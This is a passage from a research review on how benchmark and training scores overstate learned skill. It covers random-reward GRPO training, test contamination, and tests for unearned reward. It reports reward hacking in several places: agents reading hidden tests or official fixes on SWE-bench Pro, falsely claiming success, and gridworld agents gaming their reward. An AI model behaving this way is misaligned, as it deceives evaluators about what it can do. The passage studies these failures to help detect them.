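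The rates can't be compared directly with the 57.1% from *BAITBENCH*, which used older models and counted any solution that relied on a planted shortcut. Gray Swan's definition is wider in another way, since it includes harmful ways of completing a task. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

A model with a low cheating rate can still have invalid benchmark scores. An agent that wasn't trying to cheat could have submitted an incomplete kernel to KernelBench and passed because the correct output was still in memory.

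## Language models that improve when trained on random rewards

A model's test score can also rise during training even when the reward carries no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open language model that specialises in mathematics. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when correct answers were rewarded, and by 21.4 points when rewards were assigned by coin flip.

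A no-learning baseline does not expose the problem, because the untrained model really does score lower.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes an answer to a question and a program compares the final result with the known solution. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word).

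A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The update makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

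Suppose the model writes four answers and a fair coin decides each reward:

| Number of rewards | Chance | Advantage with a reward | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 in 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Within each row, the four advantages add up to zero. Every answer is equally likely to get a reward, so its expected advantage is zero too. With one reward, for example, it is ¼ × 1.73 − ¾ × 0.58 = 0. The coin also ignores what the answer says, so the expected update is

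$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i)] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y_i)] = 0$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$.

When a good model is trained on random rewards, most of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the unrewarded ones, as Shao and colleagues point out. The high share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why the model improves. For example, if three of four answers are correct and two of the four get a reward, an average of 1.5 correct answers become more likely and 1.5 become less likely.

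Even when the expected update is zero, each individual update pushes the model in some direction, so its weights drift and its accuracy can rise or fall. Drift alone does not explain why accuracy rose so often in this model.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues tried several rewards, each with about 300 training steps:

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
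|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 | – |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

AIME is a harder competition for school students. Rewarding wrong answers may have helped partly because many were close to the right one, so the reward still favoured reasoning that was mostly sound.

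Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, eventually raised the model's MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no reward and therefore cause no update. With a probability of zero, the model did not change.

The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions did not exist when developers trained these models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so Shao and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences below about 2 points.

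Unlike Qwen models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Many researchers tested only Qwen models, so they could have credited a training method with gains that depended on a property of the model.

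### Answers that contain computer code

Before training with random rewards, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

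Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthened the model's habit of writing code, which already helped it. But if answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the switch to code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to only about 59%, roughly half of the observed gain. The model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

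They tested the explanation by making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6, so using code does not help every model.

They also withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer improved performance, but rewarding wrong answers still gave the full gain on MATH-500. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. Rewarding answers without long repetitions also helped the Qwen mathematics models, which repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo do.

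### Whether clipping favours likely answers

Strengthening an existing habit requires some force that does not average out to zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that it comes from clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. The algorithm writes a batch of answers with the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then makes several updates from them. For each token it calculates the ratio

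$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces ratios outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative.

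Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes upward pushes above 1.2 and downward pushes below 0.8, so on average it pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities.

This pull is weaker for common tokens. Clipping pulls down a token with a probability of 0.02 once it exceeds 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible. Shao and colleagues conclude that rare tokens have trouble becoming common, while common tokens can become even more common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tokens that start a piece of code are common.

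Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. In two of the three methods used to remove clipping, the algorithm made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1. These runs had an eighth as many updates, which could also explain the smaller gains.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the researchers calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

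That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because the larger part is noise that averages to zero. A much smaller effect could still build up over hundreds of steps if it kept acting in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's answers less varied. But less variety doesn't explain the gains either, because accuracy could also rise when answers became more varied, and training could narrow a model's answers to a set of bad ones.

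Both groups repeated their runs, so one lucky seed cannot account for the disagreement. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation, although Chen and colleagues had published contrary results two months earlier.

### Whether the model had memorised the test

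A model that has seen the test questions during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, may only need a push to repeat the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this contamination by showing models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue:

| Model and test | Completed the question exactly | Gave the correct answer |
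|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench contains questions published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's release. The contrast between the model's results on MATH-500 and LiveMathBench means it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025, which matches the pattern of gains from random rewards.

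Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The new problems were long chains of calculations with decimal answers, unlike most of MATH-500. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with these, even if it doesn't depend on memory. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, so it was not just reciting stored answers.

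Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. As they trained the Qwen model on wrong rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full texts rose. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo.

They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. They treated questions that the model answered incorrectly before training but correctly afterwards as memorised. Restoring the original weights in parts of those layers lowered accuracy on a set of these questions from 98% to 86%.

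Some of these questions may not be memorised, since an answer can also change by luck or because the model formats it better. Yan and colleagues report that the original model scored 78% on the same set, which is hard to reconcile with how they chose the set unless the model's answers vary a lot between tests.

Their final audit weakens the suspicious part of the network only when a detector finds signs of memorisation in a question. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and changed nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The result is good evidence that some of the gain depended on memory, but it doesn't explain the other 109 answers.

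### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from how researchers tested the model before training. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts (the text around each question) on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Prompt | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8% |
| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% |
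| Instructions from another training project | 63.2% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

Training with random rewards raised the model's score with the default prompt to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above its starting score but only 2 points above the untrained model's score with placeholder text. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, almost 10 points above the best untrained result. That untrained result is somewhat inflated because the best of five prompts was chosen on the test itself, and Shao and colleagues found that random text doesn't always help.

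Formatting explains some of the low starting score. With the default prompt, the grading program could read only 78.9% of the answers. If the unreadable answers were correct as often as the rest, making them readable would add about 13 points, close to the 13.8 points the model gained when training rewarded any boxed answer.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardized tests. They found that most of the papers considerably understated the untrained models' scores. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's official chat format lowered its starting score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format.

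Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. A low starting score would help explain why results differ so much between research groups, but it cannot explain every case, since some models improved greatly on newly generated problems.

### Models that improve on new problems

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination does not fully explain the gains, since models other than Qwen also improved. Without clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. But Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on this test. The result therefore shows that the effect extends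 beyond Qwen, but it does not show that the effect occurs without contamination.

They propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss compared with correct rewards is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

measured in reward before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the answers are right, 3 if 12 are right and 0.94 if 15 are right. The random variation shrinks in the same way, which fits the smoother training curves of stronger models.

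The formula explains steady performance better than improvement. It gives the same expected loss for a model with one right answer in 16 as for a model with 15 right answers. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. But random rewards still don't push the model towards correct answers on average.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided memorised questions by generating new arithmetic word problems. They tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training:

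- **After 34 billion tokens**, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than 0.5 points on average.
- **After 3,896 billion tokens**, at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Random rewards added only 4.3.
- **After 5 billion more tokens** of specially selected data, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

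These gains cannot come from remembering the test questions. To check whether the later version benefited only because it wrote better answers, Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. With answers from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier one gained 0.6. Something about the later model itself made it easier to improve, and the number of correct answers in a group cannot explain this.

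They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one run with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, none of 32 runs ever scored above 23%. The model could apparently improve at mathematics without any problems to solve, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task.

Mao and colleagues therefore suggest using random-reward training to probe what a model can nearly do already. They prove that the reward carries no information about correctness, provided that no training decision depends on correctness. Picking the best run breaks that condition because it requires knowing the correct answers. The best-run figures still show that a few hundred random updates can produce a much more accurate model, much as Gan and Isola found good models close to a pretrained one. The average gain is the fairer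 measure of the probe, but it varied widely across 12 versions from the later stage of training, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 in only three.

They do not know how the improvement works. The model may only learn to produce its existing correct answers more reliably.

### Random rewards as a control

Whatever the mechanism, random rewards are a useful control for claims that a training method taught a model to reason. The experimenter trains a second copy of the model with the same questions, settings and number of steps, but assigns rewards by coin flip. In their 2026 conference summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend such controls and tests on several model families.

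| Model and test | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |

In Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain that correct rewards produced, so the full gain overstates how much the information in the correct rewards contributed. In OLMo-2, nearly all the improvement required correct rewards. The Qwen results do not show that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model anything.

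The 7.7-point difference is not a precise measure of what the model learned from the correct rewards, either. It would be only if the model made the same 21.4-point improvement in both runs and the correct rewards added the rest. But with correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first and later fell, while its answers in ordinary language became more accurate, so it may have gained much of its final score in a different way. Random-reward runs also vary so much that a single control run could be misleading.

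Even when a model's gain depends on correct rewards, the model may not rely on the reasoning it writes down. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with correct rewards on 40 tasks. They cut off its written reasoning at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. On tasks where the reasoning hardly mattered, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning became reliably more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

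### Wrong rewards in offline learning

Misleading rewards can also produce good policies outside language models. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recordings and cannot try out actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Anqi Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros or the negatives of the true rewards. On many of these datasets, the algorithms still learned policies that performed well and avoided unsafe behaviour.

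Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of cautious algorithms and one-sided data. Offline algorithms often treat actions missing from the recordings as likely to turn out badly, because the data contain no evidence about those actions. This encourages the agent to stay in situations that the recordings cover.

Suppose the recordings show a robot that walks well, and each one stops if the robot falls. The algorithm values every recorded step at its reward label and every unrecorded step at $-c$. If all the labels are zero, walking for 100 steps is worth 0, while falling after 20 steps is worth $-80c$ because the remaining 80 steps are unrecorded. The best policy is therefore to keep walking, even though all the labels are the same.

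If walking truly earns 3 points per step and somebody reverses the labels, each step counts as −3. Walking is still the better choice as long as $c > 3$. An ordinary agent that could explore would soon discover that falling avoids the negative rewards.

The result depends on which behaviors are missing from the recordings. If they also showed the robot standing still for long periods at 1 point per step, the reversed labels would make standing (−1) look better than walking (−3), and caution would not keep the robot from choosing to stand. Li and colleagues prove that offline learning can find a nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, but only if the data meet certain conditions.

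A cautious algorithm avoids the mistakes that lead to falls because the recordings stop when a fall occurs, whereas simple imitation, which copies every recording equally, would copy those mistakes too.

Li and colleagues recommend accounting for this effect when interpreting offline benchmarks. For example, suppose an algorithm scores 90 when trained with a new method of estimating rewards. Training it again with every reward label set to zero would show how much of that score depended on the estimates. If it then scores 88, the recordings and the algorithm's caution could have produced nearly all of the original score.

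## How the cases compare, and which tests reveal which channel

Training a second copy with meaningless rewards reveals gains that the reward did not cause. This check would not work on a customer-service agent that does nothing, because there is no training to repeat. The right check depends on what the test restarted, repeated or did not clear, and on whether the agent had to discover the side channel.

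| Case | What restarted, repeated or stayed | Would an untrained policy collect the reward? | Did the agent have to discover the channel? | How people noticed | Conclusion it distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots stood up after a fall | The robot's upright position | Partly | Only to fall on purpose | Counting resets and comparing two scores | A higher reward rate means better running |
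| Video-game agents that respawn | The character, but not its score | Only if deaths cost nothing | Yes, in Q*bert and Road Runner | Strange play; AgarCL's designers planned for it | A higher score means more progress |
| Control tasks solved by guessing | The draw of a new random policy | Yes, the best of many would | No | Scoring thousands of random networks | Solving the task shows that an algorithm can learn |
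| Atari programs that replay a sequence | An identical game | No | Yes, by search | Making actions repeat at random | A high score means that the agent reacts to the screen |
| Customer-service tasks passed by doing nothing | A database that was already correct | Yes | No | Running an agent that stops at once | A pass means that the agent applied the rules |
| State left over between runs | Memory, outputs and old answers | Rarely | Usually | Reading records and rerunning programs | The agent solved the task itself |
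| Language models trained on random rewards | Ability from earlier training | No, it scores lower | No | Training a second copy by coin flip | Correct rewards taught the model to reason |

In five of the cases, the score is poor evidence that the policy has the intended skill. The exceptions are guessing and random rewards, where the policy may have the skill and the mistake is about where it came from. Retesting the finished policy can't correct that mistake. For example, retesting the good networks that Oller and colleagues drew at random wouldn't reveal that they were never trained.

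### Matching tests to channels

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No-learning baseline | Reward that a random or idle policy collects | Exploits that take training or search to find |
| Counting and charging resets | Reward that depends on frequent restarts | Channels that have nothing to do with resets |
| Perturbing actions or starting states | Memorised sequences | Constant and idle policies, which nothing disturbs |
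| Freezing the policy | Reward that depends on continued learning | Exploits that are already part of the policy |
| Closing the channel and rerunning | How much of the score depends on that channel | Every other channel |
| Random-reward control | Gains that need no information from the reward | Channels that are open in the test itself |
| Reading the recorded run | What the agent did, including shortcuts nobody expected | Shortcuts that look like ordinary work |
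| Performance measure hidden from the agent | High reward without the intended result | Whatever the second measure also leaves out |

The baseline is the easiest test to run first, but random and idle policies can be too weak. ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. An idle agent would fail them all. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that searches a room in a fixed order, based on where objects lay in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. The script solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, while the best trained model they tested solved 91.8%. The script learned nothing from reward and never checked whether its actions had worked, so a high score on ALFWorld is no evidence that an agent does either of these things.

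A still stronger baseline is an agent that tries to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing agent that looks for the highest score it can get without doing the tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that BenchJack came close to a perfect score on nine of ten benchmarks. These results measure how much an agent could score if it set out to cheat, but not how much of an ordinary agent's score came from cheating.

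The results of perturbation tests are easy to overinterpret. When Chen and Chen made 30% of the script's manipulations fail silently, its success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that had no effect restored it to 100%, so the large drop came from one missing rule. The best trained model's score could mislead in the other direction. It solved 87.3% of the games even though it repeated a silently failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, because it discovered the failure later, when its next step was impossible.

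Penalizing resets can change the task as well as the score. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* reports that the older algorithm TRPO performed about the same whether or not it trained with resets and a penalty for them, which suggests that the penalty did not change the task. Wan and colleagues found larger effects with other algorithms, so experimenters should check the penalty's effect on each algorithm they test.

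Freezing a policy can also mislead in both directions. A memorised sequence of Atari actions keeps its score when frozen, while a policy with some real skill can collapse. The latter may have happened in AgarCL, where Mohamed and colleagues froze policies and the agents' cells then changed size.

### Reading what the agent did

Designers can read transcripts of agents' runs before they publish a benchmark. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which introduces a set of healthcare tasks, describes doing this with several agents on each new task. If an agent finds an unintended shortcut, such as a leaked scoring script, the designers rework the task.

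Luo and colleagues used language-model judges to review 3,810 completed runs that had passed on five benchmarks. They counted a pass as unearned if it did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test, which is a wider category than reward that an untrained policy would collect. On SWE-bench Pro, they found confirmed exploitation in 24% of passed tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the exploitation consisted of finding the official fix in the project's history. The test conditions differed between models, so the figures don't show that newer models exploit tasks less.

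Reading only the passes also creates a selection effect, because a task drops out of the sample if a model stops copying the answer and then fails. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5's rate was 66.7% instead of 73%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the drop.

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which are the hard ones.

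### A second score that the agent never receives

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small grid worlds with two scores. The agent receives the reward and learns from it. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers wanted.

In one world, the agent should sail a boat clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by completing laps. The hidden score counts clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion, so going back and forth earns nothing. In another world, the agent should water tomatoes, and its reward is the number that look watered. It can make every tomato look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

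Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in these worlds. Both learned to earn high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure. In the boat race, any given reward is equally likely whether the agent sails laps or goes back and forth (a likelihood ratio of 1), so no amount of reward can show which it was doing.

The method requires someone to define success and measure it. This is easy in a grid world, where the program tracks the state of every tomato, but Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each of their hidden performance functions fits only one environment. Simpler second measures can still help, such as levels completed in Q*bert or steps before a robot's first fall.

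A hidden measure needs its own no-learning baseline, because an agent wandering at random will water some tomatoes. Experimenters also have to avoid using the measure to select agents, because keeping the agent with the best hidden score optimizes that score.

### Dividing a score into four parts

A no-learning baseline and a closed channel are more informative together than separately. Suppose experimenters test a trained agent and an untrained policy, each with the channel open and closed:

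| | Channel open | Channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 100 | 55 |
| Untrained policy | 30 | 5 |

The trained agent's 100 points then divide as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 5 | 5 |
| Learning that survives closure | 55 − 5 | 50 |
| Unearned reward from the channel | 30 − 5 | 25 |
| Learned exploit | (100 − 55) − (30 − 5) | 20 |

The base reward is also unearned, because the untrained policy collects it, but it does not come from this channel. The learned exploit is the channel's value to the trained agent minus its value to the untrained one.

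Subtracting the baseline alone gives 100 − 30 = 70, which combines 50 points of learning that remains when the channel is closed with 20 points from the exploit. Closing the channel alone lowers the score by 100 − 55 = 45, which is the inflation measure used in audits of language-model agents. That figure combines the 20 points from the exploit with 25 points that any policy would have collected. Separating learning, exploit and points available to any policy requires all four scores. Wan and colleagues' experiment with random resets has only three, because they never ran the random policy with resets.

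Chen and Chen's results contain all four. At every step, ALFWorld gives agents a list of possible actions, which includes taking the target only when the target is there. An agent can therefore find the target by reading the list instead of the description of the room. To close this channel, Chen and Chen added actions to the list that weren't possible. The score of a model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 91.8% to 83.6%, while the same model's score before that training rose from 18.7% to 19.4%. The 91.8% divides into 19.4 points of base reward, 64.2 of surviving learning, about −1 of unearned reward (a difference of one game) and about 9 of learned exploit.

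But the 9 points understate how much the list could supply. When Chen and Chen emptied every description but left the list intact, the trained model still solved 74.6% of the games. With empty descriptions and a false list, it solved 23.9%. The false list alone lowered the solve rate by 8 points, empty descriptions alone by 17, and both together by 68. Each source could largely replace the other, so a small drop after closing one channel does not mean the agent ignored it.

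### What the division assumes

The calculation assumes that closing the channel leaves the task otherwise unchanged. In one task, agents had to reconstruct a robot's design from its parts, and three models passed by downloading a description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked network access, only one of nine new attempts passed. The block removed access to the answer, but it also prevented the successful agent from installing a standard library for reading 3D shapes, so the agent had to write its own. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a harder task.

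The experimenters must also decide whether to retrain the agent. If they freeze it and close the channel, the 55 measures how well this particular policy does without the channel. If they retrain it with the channel closed, the new score measures how well the algorithm does when the channel was never available. If the retrained agent scored 80, the channel would have added only 20 points to what the algorithm could achieve, although the first policy lost 45 without it. Machado and colleagues retrained the Brute with sticky actions, so its collapse shows that the method fails in a noisy game, not just that an old sequence stops working.

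A frozen agent may also fail because the altered test is unfamiliar. Chen and Chen acknowledge this about their false lists and suggest training a control agent on altered games. But even a harmless change can disrupt learning during retraining. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in the continuing version of Humanoid, three of the four algorithms ended up below the random policy, even after they subtracted the 100 again.

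Calling the last 20 points a learned exploit assumes that skill and the channel add to the score separately. If a channel instead doubled every policy's score, the trained agent would go from 50 to 100 and the untrained one from 5 to 10. The formula would then give a learned exploit of 45 points, although the agent had learned nothing about the channel.

The remainder can also be negative. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the idle agent that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 38%. Suppose a repaired test requires a correct explanation for each refusal, so the idle agent drops to 0%. A competent agent scores 50% on both versions. The formula then gives 50 points of surviving learning, 38 of unearned reward and −38 of learned exploit. The last term is negative because the competent agent used skill to earn the same points that the idle agent got by doing nothing.

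### Enough runs to see the difference

Each of the four scores is an average over several runs. If each average has a standard error of $s$, a difference between two of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the learned exploit, which is calculated from all four, has a standard error of $2s$. With ten runs per cell and a standard deviation of 20, the surviving learning is 50 ± 19 and the learned exploit is 20 ± 26, using 95% intervals. Only the surviving learning is clearly above zero. Narrowing the learned exploit's interval to ± 10 would take about 62 runs per cell. Testing the same frozen agents with the channel open and closed usually takes fewer runs, because differences between agents cancel out.

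These intervals assume roughly normal results, but reinforcement learning results often include a few severe failures. Patterson and colleagues describe a navigation task, PuddleWorld, on which the algorithm DQN fails badly in about 5% of runs. A set of ten runs will include no such failure 60% of the time. In their example, none of the ten runs failed, and four of five methods for calculating a confidence interval gave a range that excluded the true average. An exploit that only one agent in 20 learns is just as easy to miss, and experimenters need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

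Patterson and colleagues also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and its width shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains most individual agents' results, so it stays wide if the agents differ. Neither interval replaces listing the results of every run when an exploit is rare.

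An average can also hide a channel within a single run. The 20 points from the learned exploit could be 20 extra points in every episode, or 1,000 extra points in 2% of episodes. In the second case, a test of 20 episodes would contain no instance of the exploit 67% of the time.

### Four checks on a recorded score

Most people who use a benchmark score cannot repeat the experiment 62 times. In October 2026, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues proposed a way to check existing scores in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ask four questions about each recorded pass:

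1. Does the benchmark's own scoring program give the same result when run again on the saved output?
2. Can the values in the answer be traced to a computation or a legitimate source?
3. Did the agent avoid falsely claiming success?
4. Do five runs of the same task stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail)?

They applied the checks to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to Terminal-Bench, with five agents on each. A pass can fail several checks, so the failures overlap:

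| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed on rescoring | 34 | 24 |
| Failed on the source of the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Failed for a false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Failed on repeated runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The 95% intervals are 15.0–32.6% for Agents' Last Exam and 35.2–49.5% for Terminal-Bench. Language models helped judge the second and third questions, but most rejections did not depend on them. Rescoring and repetition alone rejected 50 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench.

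An earned pass can fail these checks, so agents may have earned more than 22.6% of their passes. A pass fails the first check if nobody can rerun the scoring program, and the fourth check is very strict. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a pass-or-fail task has a 67% chance of getting mixed results in five runs. Its recorded pass is still earned, though it is a poor guide to the agent's reliability.

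The fourth check is noisy as well. Sediqin and colleagues repeated tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two series. Results changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one series, and on 46.0% in the other, which used 50 of the same tasks. Unstable passes tended to score lower when repeated, and unstable failures tended to score higher. Across all tasks the changes almost cancelled out, so an average would have hidden them.

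Sediqin and colleagues tested the second check by planting correct answers in runs that had passed it. The check caught 36 of 38 planted answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a program in the run had written out. It would therefore usually miss an agent that has its code print a copied answer.

The checks are also weak against some unearned reward. An idle customer-service agent would get the same score on rescoring and in every repeated run, and would make no false claims. The second check would presumably reach no verdict, because there would be no answer values to trace. That counts as a failure, but an agent that refused the refund for the right reason might fail in the same way. Caban writes of agreement between judges that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion," and the same is true of repeated runs.

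### Channels that nobody has thought of

No list of tests can rule out a channel that nobody has thought of. Leike and colleagues write that their own test suite "can only point out the presence of a problem ...".

While repairing a SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the protected material from the project's history, and the recorded command for reading it stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they deleted that copy, none of the next attempts reached the test. They therefore distinguish closing a route, which means that the known exploit fails, from closing a channel, which means that no new attempt reaches the same information by any route.

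Even a clean result covers only a limited number of attempts. If agents find a channel one time in seven, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. A clean result also goes out of date. Luo and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro tasks that both had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 did not, and GPT-5.1 exploited one that GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

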